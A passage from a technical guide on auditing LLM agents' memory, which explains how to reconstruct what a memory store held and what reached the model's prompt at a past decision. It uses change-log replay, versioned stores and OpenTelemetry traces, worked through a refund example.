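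For an agent like this, the log has to cover file operations. It should include the path and the text the tool returned, because a file search may return only a few matching lines. It should also identify the commit (git's name for a saved version), though even that may not be enough, since an agent can read an edit on its own computer before committing it.

Letta's older system also put some information from memory in the prompt without a search. It searched for entries on request, but the list of all their tags was always in the model's context. An agent might therefore have the tag "company_policy" in its context without ever having read the entry it belonged to.

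A memory entry can also reach the prompt through conversation history. Some software, such as Unique's toolkit for building agents, can save the results of tool calls and put them back into the prompt on later turns. Suppose a customer starts a conversation with the shop on 7 March, and the agent looks up the refund limit with a tool. When the customer returns to the conversation on 9 March, the harness replays the earlier result instead of searching again. m2 is therefore active in its 200-euro wording, a day after the shop lowered the limit to 50 euros. The log for 9 March is empty, so to find m2 the investigator has to go back to the start of the conversation and check whether the old result was still in the history.

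A cached search result can lead an investigator to the wrong version of a memory entry, even when the result is only minutes old. To save time, a harness may keep the results of a recent search and reuse them when the same query comes up. If the memory service writes the log, the reuse isn't recorded, because no request reached the service. If the harness writes the log, the reuse may look like a new search. The harness should mark the result as cached and refer to the original search, so that the investigator looks for the entry's wording at that earlier time.

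Sub-agents make reconstruction harder because the retrieved text changes before it reaches the main agent. The shop's main agent might ask a helper to check the customer's history. The helper searches memory, receives m2 and m3, and replies, "The customer qualifies for a full refund." The search record belongs to the helper. Both entries were active in the helper's model calls, but neither was in the prompt of the main agent, which made the decision. The helper's reply omits the 200-euro limit and doesn't show that the information came from memory. An investigator can reconstruct this only if the main agent's record identifies the helper's run.

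### Tying a search to a model call

A list of searches and a list of model calls are of limited use if nothing connects them. Timestamps may be enough to match them on a lightly used system, but they fail when two runs for the same customer overlap or when several searches finish just before one model call.

A shared identifier links a search to the model calls that used its results. Suppose the shop's harness labels the search s1 and the model call that approved the refund c4. It writes s1 in the search record. In the record of c4, it writes the run's identifier, s1, and the entries it placed in the prompt, m2 and m3. The investigator can then go from the refund to c4, follow the reference to s1, and see that the search returned m1 but the harness left it out of the prompt. One search may need links to several model calls, because a retry or a later step can use the same results.

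When the model itself requests the search, a suitable identifier usually exists already. In Letta, the message that contains a tool's result also contains the identifier of the tool call that produced it (*LettaAPI.Model.ToolReturnMessage*). Letta also records which messages and steps belong to which run. Letta's *Steps* describes the provider trace, which contains the request sent to the model's provider and the identifiers of the step and the run. The investigator can use this trace to check whether the search result was in the request instead of inferring it.

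The provider trace also gives the type of each call, such as an agent step or a summarization. If an entry appears only in a summarization call, it was active in the run, but the model that decided on the refund may have received a paraphrase of it, or nothing.

An automatic search has no tool call behind it, so the harness has to create the identifier. In a Mem0 search request, the *run_id* field works as a filter. A developer who entered the current run's identifier there to label the search would restrict it to memories filed under that run, and the search could miss everything the agent had learned before.

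### What memory libraries keep by default

Mem0, Letta and LangGraph (LangChain's framework for agents that keep state) return similar information about each entry. They differ more in whether a record of the search exists afterwards.

| System | What a search returns for each entry | What remains afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Mem0, hosted | Identifier, text, combined score, creation and update times | An event with the request, results and times |
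| Letta, older archival memory | Text, tags, creation time, fused score and two ranks | A message in the agent's history, if the agent made the search |
| Letta, MemFS | Text from files | Messages from file tools; nothing for files that load automatically |
| LangGraph store | Namespace, key, stored value, creation and update times, sometimes a score | Whatever the application or its tracing software saves |

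Mem0's hosted service comes closest to a ready-made retrieval record. Mem0's *Get Events* lists searches among the operations that produce events, and suggests storing the events for audits. Each event contains the original payload, the results, and the times when processing started and ended. The payload is probably the query as the caller sent it, before Mem0 cleaned and enriched it. The documentation doesn't specify which fields the stored results contain, so a company should inspect a few real events before relying on them. The documented search response also doesn't include the event's identifier, so the harness would have to match events to model calls by content and time, or save each response itself with an identifier it assigns.

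Saved responses can still have gaps. Mem0 lets callers restrict which fields a search returns, so a saved response may lack the update time. In the open-source version, the information returned with each memory also depends on the storage system. That version can return the threshold it applied and a breakdown of each score into components such as meaning, keywords and matching names, but only if the developer requests these details with the search.

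In Letta's older memory, the agent's own search tool returns scores and ranks, but its documented results have no identifier. An investigator working from an agent's message history would therefore have to match entries by their text. The timestamp in the result doesn't help to identify the version, because it is the creation time and doesn't change if someone edits the entry. Letta's *Search Archival Memory*, which documents the equivalent request for outside software, lists an identifier but no score. Letta has since marked that request as deprecated.

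LangGraph returns an object for each search result. According to LangChain's *SearchItem*, the object has a namespace (a path, such as a folder for one user) and a key, which together identify the entry. It has no field for the query, the search or the run, so a developer who wants to reconstruct searches later should save these with the results, along with the search settings.

None of these result formats has a field for a version number or for the state of the index. Weaviate's memory service returns much the same core fields as Mem0: an identifier, text, two timestamps and a score. In a pilot for their evaluation protocol, Ding and colleagues also identified governance fields that current memory wrappers don't expose. An update time can stand in for a version number if the store changes it at every edit. A substitute for the index state is harder to find, and the practical option is to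 log the index's build or last update separately.

A retrieval service from Pinecone, a search infrastructure company, keeps more complete logs. It saves a trace of every query, with its steps, tool calls and search strategy. According to Pinecone's *Fetch the recorded trace for a query turn*, the service always saves this trace, so developers don't have to turn it on.

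## Snapshots and change histories of the memory store

A search record may identify an entry without giving its text. The refund shop's log for 3 March might list m2, m3 and m1, but by 20 March the store has a new wording for m2 and no m3. To find out what the model could have read under those identifiers, an investigator has to recover the store as it stood on 3 March. The shop could have kept full copies of the store, a log of changes to replay, or rows with the dates each wording entered and left the store. If it keeps memory in files, version control can also preserve the earlier versions.

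### Replaying a change log

The simplest method is to copy the whole store at regular intervals. A nightly snapshot is easy to read, but it misses any entry created and deleted between two copies. An entry created at 10 a.m. and deleted at 4 p.m. the same day won't appear in any nightly snapshot, although the agent may have used it during those six hours.

A change log fills these gaps. Each record needs a position (a number that rises with every change), the time, the operation, the entry's identifier and its complete new text. It should also identify who or what made the change. If the software merges two entries, it should log the whole merge at one position. Otherwise a replay could stop partway through the merge and produce a store that no agent searched.

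Suppose the refund shop's software took a snapshot on the evening of 1 March, at log position 100. Leaving out other customers, the snapshot contains m1, m2 and m3. The log continues as follows:

| Position | Date | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 101 | 2 March | Create m5, the complaint about a late delivery |
| 102 | 5 March | Create m4, "Escalate refunds over 100 euros" |
| 103 | 8 March | Change m2 from 200 to 50 euros |
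| 104 | 12 March | Delete m3 |

To recover the store at the time of the refund, the investigator follows these steps:

1. Find the target position, which is that of the last change before the search. For the search of 3 March it is 101.
2. Load the latest snapshot taken at or before the target position. Here that is the snapshot at 100, with m1, m2 in its 200-euro wording, and m3.
3. Read the next record in the log. If its position is higher than the target, stop.
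4. Otherwise apply the change: add the entry, replace its text or remove it. Then go back to step 3.

The replay applies record 101, which adds m5, and stops when it reaches 102. The recovered store holds m1, the old version of m2, m3 and m5. It doesn't hold m4, because the shop created that entry two days later.

If each record also keeps the old text, the investigator can work backwards from today's store instead. Undoing 104, 103 and 102 brings back m3, returns m2 to 200 euros and removes m4. This is quicker for a recent run and doesn't need a snapshot.

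Snapshots are still useful for checking the log. Replaying the log from one snapshot to the next should reproduce the second snapshot exactly. If it doesn't, something changed the store without writing to the log, such as a script that edited the database directly, and any reconstruction from that period is doubtful.

Replay should follow the order of the log, because timestamps can be wrong. *poc-memory* (Overstreet, 2026) describes a bug that caused this in Overstreet's own memory software. The software recorded each deletion by copying the entry's previous version, including the old timestamp and author, so nobody could tell who had deleted the entry or when. Suppose the shop's log had the same fault and someone had last edited m3 on 20 February. The deletion of 12 March would then be dated 20 February, and a replay by date would remove m3 before the refund, while a replay in log order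 would still show it as active then.

### When a fact was true and when the store learned it

Some stores keep their history in the main table. Each wording of an entry has its own row, with the times at which it entered and left the store. An edit closes the old row and adds a new one, while a deletion closes the row without removing it. The store at time *t* consists of every row for which

start ≤ *t* < end

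and a row that is still current has no end. The second comparison is strict so that at the moment of an edit only the new wording counts. *Time and Space* makes a related point about the memory of an earlier agent: *Time and Space* (2026) describes its timestamps as an attribute of each memory, which is different from an interval during which a fact holds.

Kyma, a data platform with a memory component, stores no end times. It never overwrites a row, so every change adds a new version, and a search uses the version with the latest update time. To recover how each entry was worded on 3 March, an investigator would take its latest version from that day or earlier.

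The dates in such a table can mean two things. The survey *Graph-based Agent Memory* (2026) distinguishes the time when an event occurs (valid time) from the time when the system records it (transaction time). A store that keeps both is called bitemporal.

Suppose the shop's management lowered the refund limit to 50 euros on 1 March, but nobody updated the agent's memory until 8 March. On 3 March, the limit in force was 50 euros, but the limit in the memory store was still 200. An auditor of the agent needs the 200-euro figure, because the agent could retrieve only what its memory store contained. The 50-euro figure still matters to the shop because it shows that the refund broke the policy in force, and that the likely cause was the week's delay in updating the memory.

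Zep, a memory service for agents, keeps both kinds of date. Rasmussen, Paliychuk and colleagues (2025), in *Zep*, describe its engine, Graphiti, which stores facts as links between people, companies and other entities. Each link has four timestamps. For the shop's two limits, they might be:

| Timestamp | What it records | 200-euro limit | 50-euro limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid | When the fact became true | 1 January | 1 March |
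| Invalid | When it stopped being true | 1 March | – |
| Created | When Graphiti added it | 15 January | 8 March |
| Expired | When Graphiti invalidated it | 8 March | – |

A message about the new limit arrives on 8 March. Graphiti extracts the fact and works out its dates, using the time of the message to interpret phrases such as "last week". A language model then compares the new fact with related facts already in the graph. If the model finds that two facts with overlapping periods contradict each other, Graphiti sets the old fact's invalid date to the new fact's valid date, here 1 March. The old fact stays in the graph. Zep's *What Is a Temporal Knowledge Graph?* likewise describes superseded facts as invalidated rather than deleted.

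For 3 March, filtering by the first two timestamps returns the 50-euro limit, while filtering by the last two returns the 200-euro limit, which is what the store contained. Rasmussen and colleagues assign the second timeline to database auditing. It remains the right one to use even if the language model fails to detect a contradiction. In that case, both limits would be current in the graph from 8 March, and an audit of a later run should find both. An audit for 3 March would still find only the 200-euro limit.

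Recovering the right fact doesn't always recover the text that reached the prompt. Zep's sample template prints each fact with its date range, which can change later. The row for the 200-euro limit now has an end date of 1 March, but its expired timestamp suggests that this end date was added on 8 March. On 3 March the limit presumably had no end date, so the investigator should remove the end date before trying to match the fact to a prompt from that day.

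The same template includes a summary of each entity, and Graphiti generates an updated summary when it recognises an entity it already has. The paper describes the four timestamps for facts but none for summaries, so an old summary may be lost. Graphiti keeps the original messages, but summarising them again with a language model may produce different wording.

Other designs need different checks. Ding and colleagues describe Engram, a system that saves each episode immediately and extracts facts from it later. The store could therefore contain a message about the new limit before it contains the extracted fact, so the investigator has to check when each was recorded. According to *Personalized State-Transition-Aware Memory for Clinical Agents* (2026), APEX-MEM only adds to its storage and resolves changes when a query arrives. The recovered store could then contain both the old and new limits,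 and the investigator would also need to know which one APEX-MEM selected at query time.

### An "as of" query in code

Some memory software can show what the store contained on a past date. *ElephantBroker* (2026), for example, describes a system that keeps event times, recording times and validity intervals to support such queries. Before relying on such a query, an investigator should check which date it uses for deletions and which version of the text it returns.

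Mnemo is an open-source memory database whose core library, mnemo-core, has an "as of" query. According to a code comment, the query returns every memory created by the requested time, "excluding memories already deleted". That could mean memories deleted by the requested time or by the time someone runs the query.

The code follows the first meaning. It requests all matching rows, including those marked as deleted, then skips any row created after the requested time or deleted at or before it. Entry m3 was deleted on 12 March, so a query for 3 March includes it. Under the second meaning, the query would skip every row that has a deletion time, so it would omit m3 even though m3 was not deleted until nine days after the requested date.

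The query can still return the wrong wording of m2. Mnemo's table has one row per identifier, and its storage interface can update a row but cannot fetch the row's earlier text. If someone edits m2 in place, the new text replaces the old. The row's creation time is still earlier than 3 March, so the query selects it and returns the new text, "Refund limit is 50 euros". This error is easier to overlook than a missing entry because the list contains the right identifiers.

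| Method used on 20 March | Entries it gives for 3 March |
|---|---|
| Replay of the change log | m1, m2 (200 euros), m3, m5 |
| Mnemo's query, after an in-place edit of m2 | m1, m2 (50 euros), m3, m5 |
| The same query, if it left out everything deleted by today | m1, m2 (50 euros), m5 |
| Opening the current store | m1, m2 (50 euros), m4, m5 |

If the row's update time is later than the run, the entry's text may have changed since. For m2, the update time would be 8 March, which is after the refund. But Mnemo also sets the update time when it archives an entry or lowers its importance, neither of which changes the text.

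A developer can avoid the problem by saving each new wording as a new row. Mnemo's record format has fields for a version number and the previous version's identifier. If the application had created a new row for the 50-euro limit on 8 March and marked the old row as deleted, the same query would return the 200-euro wording for 3 March.

The query also covers only entries filed under one agent and one conversation thread, so it could miss a shop-wide rule such as m2 or anything the agent learned in an earlier conversation. It requests at most 10,000 rows and doesn't fetch the rest.

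The method of deletion also affects what can be recovered. Mnemo marks the row as deleted by default, which is why m3 survives in the example. A hard delete removes the row, and the logged event contains the entry's identifier but not its text. SurrealDB's *Forgetting memories* describes a similar distinction in Spectron, the company's memory system, where retired memories stay in storage for audits, while erasure removes the content. A user can retire memories by describing them in ordinary language, and Spectron then searches for entries with a similar meaning. One request could therefore affect several entries, and a change log should list each of them.

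Mnemo's deletion events can't replace a change log. The code writes the same kind of event when it only archives an entry or lowers its importance, so replaying those events as deletions would remove entries that were still in the store.

The documentation for a later release of Mnemo describes a chain of hashes that lets an auditor detect changes to old records without access to the database. The auditor can't use the hashes to recover a record's original text, such as the 200-euro wording.

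### Memory kept in files

When memory files are stored in git, as in Letta's MemFS, each commit identifies a complete set of files. If the harness saved the commit's identifier when it read the memory, an investigator can open exactly those files.

Choosing a commit by date is less reliable because the date comes from the computer that made the commit, and another computer may not have received the change until hours later. The harness should record which commit the agent's copy of the files is on. It should also save a hash of each file it reads, so that uncommitted edits can be detected.

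Managed Agents, Anthropic's platform for hosted agents, keeps a history of memory changes without git. Anthropic's *Using agent memory* describes stores that appear to the agent as folders of text files. Each change to a file creates a new version, which only redaction can alter afterwards. According to Anthropic's *Memory Versions*, each version also records whether the change created, modified or deleted the memory, and which session, user or API key made it.

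To reconstruct the store as it was at the time of the refund on 3 March, the investigator takes each memory's latest version up to that time and leaves out any memory for which that version is a deletion. The deletion record for m3 contains no text, but the version before it does. The investigator should only read old versions, because Anthropic has no separate restore operation and writing old text back would change the live store.

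The history may not go back far enough. Anthropic guarantees each version for 30 days, counted from when the software wrote it, not from when a newer version replaced it. Anthropic also always keeps recent versions, but the guide doesn't define how many. If the agent saved the 200-euro limit on 15 January, that version was 64 days old on 20 March, although it had been current until 8 March. It would survive only if it counted as recent. Anthropic advises companies that need a longer history to export the versions.

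The investigator also has to look in the right store. In Managed Agents, a dreaming session consolidates memories into a new store. The guide suggests moving sessions to the new store and then archiving or deleting the original. If the shop had switched stores on 10 March, the version from the day of the refund would be in the original store, and deleting that store would have removed its entire history.

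### When memory changes during a run

A single snapshot taken at the start of a run may not cover the whole run, because the agent and others may write to memory while the run is in progress. Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* presents concurrent work by several agents on one store as a feature, and changes made in one session reach the other sessions that share the store.

Suppose the shop's agent starts another run at 14:00 on 8 March. At 14:03 it searches memory and receives the 200-euro limit. A manager changes the limit to 50 euros at 14:05. At 14:08 the agent searches again and receives the new limit, but the earlier result is still in the conversation history, so the next prompt contains both. A memory snapshot from the start of the run would contain only the 200-euro limit, and one from the end would contain only the 50-euro limit.

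Recording a log position with each model call covers both searches. The harness records 102 with the call after the first search and 103 with the call after the second. The investigator can then replay the log to either position without a copy of the store from that afternoon. Retrieved text that stays in the conversation history still corresponds to the log position of its original search, so the harness should also record a position with each search and link the search to the calls that used its results.

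The store could change between the search and the harness reading the log position, so the harness can read the position both before and after the search. If the two positions match, no logged change occurred in between. If they differ, the harness should save both, which leaves the investigator only a few possible states to compare. If the search index lags behind the store, the harness also needs the last position the index had processed.

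This method is also much cheaper than copying the store for each run. Take a store of 10,000 entries with 500 bytes of text each, so that a full copy takes 5 MB. It serves 1,000 runs a day, each with ten model calls, and changes 200 times a day. If each position takes 8 bytes, the amounts are:

| What the company saves | Per day | Per year |
|---|---|---|
| A full copy for every run | 5 GB | 1.8 TB |
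| The text of 200 changes | 100 kB | 37 MB |
| One full copy a day | 5 MB | 1.8 GB |
| A log position for every model call | 80 kB | 29 MB |

The last three rows total about 5.2 MB a day, roughly a thousandth of the first row. With a daily copy, a replay also never has to go through more than about 200 changes.

These figures exclude embeddings, which can be larger than the text. Zep, for example, uses vectors of 1,024 numbers for the names of entities. At four bytes per number, each vector takes about 4 kB, eight times the size of a 500-byte entry. With one vector per entry, a full copy would grow from 5 MB to about 46 MB, and 1,000 copies would take 46 GB. A company can leave the vectors out and recompute them if it needs to repeat a search, as long as it still has the same embedding model.

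### Checkpoints of the agent

A checkpoint, from which a crashed run can resume, holds only the working state of one run at one step, so it is not a snapshot of the memory store. In *Your Agent Has a Transcript, Not Memory*, a blog post for the database vendor Kurrent, Murty distinguishes LangGraph's checkpoints from products such as Mem0, which select memories for later use.

A checkpoint that includes the conversation can preserve memory text that a search or file tool returned, even if the store later changes. For that text, the checkpoint is better evidence than the store's history because it shows that the entry reached the run. The checkpoint usually won't contain entries the run never retrieved, or show who wrote the ones it did retrieve. It may also lack memory that the harness adds to the system prompt separately for each call.

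Some checkpoints contain only references. When Mnemo loads one, it fetches the current row for each saved memory identifier. A checkpoint from 3 March would come back with the 50-euro limit, unless the application had also saved the old text in the checkpoint's state. If a row no longer exists, the code leaves it out without reporting an error. An investigator can find these omissions by comparing the checkpoint's list of identifiers with the entries that came back.

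The agent framework agentfootprint saves more about each decision. In an example from its *Causal memory deep-dive*, an agent rejects a loan application because the credit score is 580 and the threshold is 600. The saved record contains both numbers, so a later change to the threshold wouldn't affect the record. A similar record of the refund could contain the 180-euro request and the 200-euro limit, so the shop could answer its main question without reconstructing the memory store.

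However, the record contains those values only because the developer wrote the comparison as a rule in the program. If the model instead applied the limit after reading it in its prompt, the decision log would not contain the comparison. agentfootprint's description of its logs as the agent's reasoning "byte-for-byte" can therefore hold only for steps that the program itself carried out.

### What could have been retrieved

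Even a perfect history of the store shows only which entries a search could have found, not which ones it returned or the harness used. The replay for 3 March gives four entries, but only m2 and m3 were in the prompt. The store's history alone is consistent with all 16 combinations of the four, including none. With thousands of entries, the history does little to identify which ones were in the prompt unless the investigator also has a record of the search or the prompt itself.

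The store's record is more useful for ruling entries out. The shop didn't write m4 until 5 March, so m4 can't have been active on 3 March. The 50-euro wording of m2 can't have been active then either, although a similar sentence could have reached the prompt from another source, such as a policy document. An entry deleted before the run is harder to exclude, because its text may have survived in the conversation history or in a cached search result.

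Akka's *How do you reconstruct what an agent knew when it decided?* recommends replaying a journal of every change to the agent's state, and calls the reconstruction "exact". The replay may be exact for whatever the journal contains, but if the journal contains only changes to the memory store, the replay shows only what was available to the agent. To show what the model received, the journal must also contain the search results and prompts. Akka also says its software masks personal data before writing to the journal, so a replay can't recover the masked text.

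Murty similarly claims that a replay in Kurrent's database returns what the agent knew at a given time, provided the company using it also logs its policies, prompts and model versions as events. A company considering such a product could test it with the refund case. A replay to 3 March should show that m1 was in the store and that the search returned it, but that the harness left it out of the prompt.

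## What OpenTelemetry traces record about memory

A company that never planned for an audit may still have a record of a past agent run, because many companies trace their software to find errors and slow operations. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project, provides formats and libraries that let a program create spans and send them to monitoring products from many vendors. The project also publishes semantic conventions, which are agreed names and meanings for the fields in a span. Wang (2026) points out in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, a post for the AI vendor TrueFoundry, that without such agreement two teams can both emit valid OpenTelemetry data and still disagree about what a model call means.

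Every span comes from instrumentation, not from the conventions themselves. Instrumentation is code that a developer writes or installs around an operation. A trace of the refund run would show the memory search only if someone had instrumented it, and would contain the memory text only if someone had also turned on content capture.

### A standard still in development

OpenTelemetry (2026) created a separate repository for its generative-AI conventions on 5 May 2026 and, according to Wang, moved the definitions there in June. The old page, OpenTelemetry's *Moved*, now holds only a notice that the project no longer maintains it. Wang writes that, as of 21 August, the new repository labelled the conventions "Development" and had no official release. Greptime (2026), a database vendor, judged in May that the core concepts had settled, but warned that names and structures could still change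 and found no public timeline for a stable version.

The field names in a trace depend on the software that produced it. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* tells developers of existing instrumentation to keep emitting the names from version 1.36.0 or earlier by default. Users get the latest names only by changing a setting, *OTEL_SEMCONV_STABILITY_OPT_IN*. A trace from 2026 may therefore still have its prompt in *gen_ai.prompt*, a field that OpenTelemetry's *Gen AI* now lists as removed. Someone who searched that trace only for the current field, *gen_ai.input.messages*, would find nothing and might conclude that the company hadn't saved the prompt.

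Telemetry can normally include a schema URL, a web address that identifies which version of the conventions the telemetry follows. OpenTelemetry had so far written only "TODO" under the schema URL heading on the new repository's front page. Until it provides a URL, a company should save the version of each instrumentation library with its traces.

### Fields that can contain memory

The span for a model call has several fields that help with reconstruction. OpenTelemetry marks the two that hold text as opt-in, so instrumentation leaves them out unless someone turns them on.

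| Field | What it holds | When it is present |
|---|---|---|
| *gen_ai.input.messages* | The chat history given to the model, in the order sent | Opt-in; users may be able to filter or truncate it |
| *gen_ai.system_instructions* | Instructions given separately from the chat history | Opt-in; users may be able to filter or truncate it |
| *gen_ai.conversation.id* | The conversation, session or thread | Required when available |
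| *gen_ai.response.id* | The model's response | Recommended |
| *gen_ai.usage.input_tokens* | The size of the input, including cached tokens | Recommended |

An investigator needs both text fields. The text of CLAUDE.md would appear in the first, and entries from ADK's automatic search in the second.

OpenTelemetry's description of these fields doesn't require instrumentation to mark where it cut the text, so an entry could be missing from the recorded messages even though the harness sent it. The token count offers the same rough check as for a captured request, but tool definitions may account for some of the difference between the count and the recorded text, because OpenTelemetry advises against recording them in full by default.

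The text may also be stored outside the trace. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for Generative AI events* defines an event, *gen_ai.client.inference.operation.details*, that records the details of a model request, including its chat history. According to Wang, this event is opt-in and can carry inputs and outputs independently of the main trace, but not every programming language supports it yet. A company may keep events in a different system from spans and for a different length of time, so an investigator who finds a span without the text should also check the stored events.

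When the text is missing, the response identifier may lead to a copy of it if the model provider stores inputs, as it can with OpenAI's Responses API. The conversation identifier is less precise, because when the refund customer returns to the same conversation on 9 March, the new run has the same identifier as the earlier one. Applications that manage their own history may lack this identifier, because OpenTelemetry relies on their developers to add it.

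OpenTelemetry defines a general *retrieval* operation for searches, with two useful fields, *gen_ai.retrieval.query.text* and *gen_ai.retrieval.documents*. The second lists the returned documents, each of which should have at least an identifier and a relevance score. For the refund search, it could list m2 with a score of 0.92, m3 with 0.81 and m1 with 0.58. This list doesn't include the entries' wording, which the shop would have to get from the memory store's history.

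If the model requested the memory search, an investigator can connect the result to later prompts by looking for the tool call's identifier in the messages of each later model call. A tool span can record this identifier in *gen_ai.tool.call.id*. The messages can also include it. In OpenTelemetry's example of *gen_ai.input.messages*, a model's request for the weather in Paris and the tool's answer have the same call identifier.

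### The memory proposal

The retrieval operation covers reading, but not writing, editing or deleting. Pull request 3250, a proposed change to OpenTelemetry's conventions, was meant to add spans for all of these. Its contents shrank during review. In another pull request, *Add Mem0 memory operation instrumentation*, the contributor nagkumar91 (2026) reported that reviewers' feedback had reduced the proposal to five fields:

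- the store's identifier and the record's identifier, both required under certain conditions;
- the record's content, the text of the query and the number of search results, all opt-in.

The memory span fields for the store's name, the scope, the similarity threshold, the expiration date, and the agent and conversation identifiers moved to a follow-up, pull request 3569. Reviewers had already removed fields for a memory's type and importance.

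For an audit, losing the threshold matters more than losing the conversation identifier, because the threshold helps to explain why an entry such as m5 is missing from the results. A memory span in the same trace as the model call doesn't need its own conversation identifier, since the model call has one.

OpenTelemetry seems to have adopted some version of the proposal since then. The old registry of generative-AI fields, where every current entry now points to the new repository, contains no memory field, which suggests that the project had not added any before the move. In August, however, Wang listed memory operations among the current conventions. Latitude's *Memory tracing*, a guide from a monitoring vendor, describes seven memory operations that it calls standard OpenTelemetry spans: creating, updating, upserting, deleting and searching records, and creating and deleting a store. (To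 upsert is to create a record or update it, without specifying which.)

Latitude's fields differ from the five that nagkumar91 listed. The singular names in the earlier list, *gen_ai.memory.record.id* and *gen_ai.memory.record.content*, suggest one record per span, which doesn't work for a search that returns three records. Latitude adds *gen_ai.memory.records*, a list in which each item has an identifier and content, with an optional score and metadata. Either the proposal changed again after nagkumar91's comment, or Latitude has extended it. An investigator should check which fields the trace actually contains, since it may match neither list.

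| What an audit needs | The five fields | Latitude's fields |
|---|---|---|
| Every returned entry | Apparently no place for more than one | Yes, if capture is on |
| Scores | No | Optional, if capture is on |
| The version of an entry | No | No field; metadata could hold it |
| A snapshot or log position | No | No |
| A link from an entry to a model call | No | No |

A harness could write "version 1" into the metadata, but other tools wouldn't look for it there. By contrast, OpenTelemetry does have a field for the agent's version.

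### The refund run with capture off and on

Suppose the shop had used Latitude's fields on 3 March, and its harness put the memory block in the system instructions. The spans for the search and for the model call that approved the refund would contain the following, apart from their times and identifiers:

| Span | Field | Capture off | Capture on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search | *gen_ai.operation.name* | search_memory | search_memory |
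| Search | *gen_ai.memory.store.id* | shop-support | shop-support |
| Search | *gen_ai.memory.record.count* | 3 | 3 |
| Search | *gen_ai.memory.query.text* | – | "refund rules, 180 euros, broken lamp" |
| Search | *gen_ai.memory.records* | – | m2, "Refund limit is 200 euros", 0.92; m3, the customer's plan, 0.81; m1, the contact preference, 0.58 |
| Model call | *gen_ai.operation.name* | chat | chat |
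| Model call | *gen_ai.usage.input_tokens* | 1,843 | 1,843 |
| Model call | *gen_ai.system_instructions* | – | Standing instructions, followed by the text of m2 and m3 |
| Model call | *gen_ai.input.messages* | – | The customer's request and the agent's earlier steps |

With capture off, the shop knows that a search returned three entries, but not which ones. The memory store held four entries that day, so there are four possible sets of three, and m2 is missing from one of them. In a store of 1,000 entries, there would be about 166 million possible sets. The count could also be missing, since it was opt-in in the five-field version.

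The token count can sometimes narrow this down. If the shop knows that the rest of the prompt took 1,800 tokens, memory accounts for the other 43. Of the four entries in the store, only m2 (20 tokens) and m3 (23 tokens) add up to 43. But this depends on luck and on a very small store. If memory had taken 35 tokens, the entries could have been m1 and m3 (12 and 23) or m2 and m5 (20 and 15), and in a large store thousands of combinations would fit.

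In Latitude's format, each returned entry's identifier is in the same opt-in list as its content, so a company that turns capture off to protect customers' data also loses the identifiers, which usually reveal much less. Latitude suggests keeping capture on and scrubbing the sensitive fields with a *redact* function. A company could presumably use this function to replace each text with a hash and keep the identifier and the score.

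With capture on, the shop can answer its question from the two spans, but only because the model-call span contains the prompt's text. A company may use separate settings for capturing memory text and prompts. If only memory text had been captured, the shop couldn't have told from the trace that the harness dropped m1.

The table treats the shop's memory as a single store, which may break Latitude's own rule that two operations share a store only if a write by one should be visible to the other. The customer's entries and the shop-wide refund limit would then belong to different stores. The shop's combined search would have to appear as two spans, one with m2 and the other with m3 and m1, and an investigator would have to merge the two lists by score to recover the order.

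Neither setting records that the results of this search went into this model call. The shared trace and the spans' times are enough to connect the search to the call only in a simple run like this one. If the memory service runs on another machine, its spans join the same trace only if the software passes the trace's identifier along with the request. Wang notes that OpenTelemetry has conventions for passing the identifier in the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting agents to outside tools.

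Developers can fill this gap by adding custom fields to OpenTelemetry traces. The shop's harness could write its list of active entries and their versions, "m2:1, m3:1", to a custom field on the model-call span. The list takes up a few bytes and contains no customer data, so the harness can keep recording it when content capture is off.

### A history built from spans

Memory spans can also provide a history of the store, even if the memory product keeps none. Latitude treats each write as a new version of a record, orders the versions by the time each span ended, and shows the differences between them. The shop could open m2, find the change from 200 to 50 euros on 8 March, and follow a link to the session that made it.

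Latitude's history includes only changes recorded in spans. If a manager changed the limit through an administration page that emits no spans, Latitude would still show 200 euros as the current wording. Each write span must also contain the whole record. If the shop's software sent only the changed part, "50 euros", the history would show the words "Refund limit is" as deleted.

Latitude also lists every time a search retrieved a record, with the query and the user. After discovering that the old limit had stayed in memory too long, the shop could use this list to find other runs that retrieved that limit between 1 and 8 March. However, the list shows which entries were returned, and some of them may not have been active. Latitude's count of the memory tokens read in a session also includes returned entries that weren't active, so for the refund run it would be 55 instead of 43.

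Reads need identifiers too. If the harness records search results without identifiers, Latitude groups those reads together and can't assign them to an entry. If the harness records identifiers without text, Latitude still counts the read towards the right entry, but nobody can check the wording the search returned.

### Instrumentation for Mem0, CrewAI and kagent

Whether a company has memory spans depends mostly on its memory software, and instrumentation for that software is at an early stage. The instrumentation package for Mem0 by nagkumar91 began as a draft in February 2026. It wraps six methods of the main memory class in Mem0's Python library, so each call to them produces a span without changing the agent's code. The package leaves out the query and memory text unless the user sets `OTEL_INSTRUMENTATION_GENAI_CAPTURE_MESSAGE_CONTENT`.

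The package names spans *search_memory* both for searches and for requests that list all of a user's memories, which involve no query or ranking. It uses *update_memory* both for adding a memory and for editing one, so a reader can't tell from the operation name alone whether an entry already existed. An earlier version recorded whether a write merged or overwrote text, but nagkumar91 later cut the package back to the five fields.

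For a time, the same pull request also included changes for LangChain, whose retriever component searches both document collections and memory. The code first labelled every retriever search as a memory search. A later version used *retrieval* by default and *search_memory* only if the developer had marked the retriever as a memory store. The contributor then removed the LangChain changes to submit them separately. Anyone who instruments a general search component has to choose between these labels, so an investigator should look for memory searches under both.

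CrewAI, a framework for teams of agents, has four memory operations: remember, recall, forget and reset. A GitHub pull request for OpenLLMetry, an open-source collection of OpenTelemetry instrumentation, adds spans for all four, with optional content capture. Its code for *remember* saves the new record's identifier, which helps find out who wrote an entry. But it also saves importance and scope, which are among the fields that reviewers removed from the proposal. So even if CrewAI and Mem0 spans are both described as following the proposal, they could still need different queries.

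In kagent, software for running agents on the Kubernetes platform, memory operations have no spans of their own. A proposal for kagent describes the traces that version 0.9.4 emitted during 48 hours in May 2026. They had spans for each agent invocation, but memory operations appeared only as web requests to a session's address. An investigator could see when a request took place and how long it took, but not that it concerned memory.

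The proposal would add spans for saving, loading and prefetching memory, and for a component that automatically extracts memories after every fifth user message. Separate spans for loading and prefetching would be especially helpful for audits if they distinguish searches the model requests from automatic ones, as ADK's two tools do. The proposal's stated purpose is to compare memory systems on speed, embedding cost and the volume of writes. Those comparisons don't require an entry's version or a link to the model call, which may help explain why these designs lack such fields.

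### How sampling removes spans

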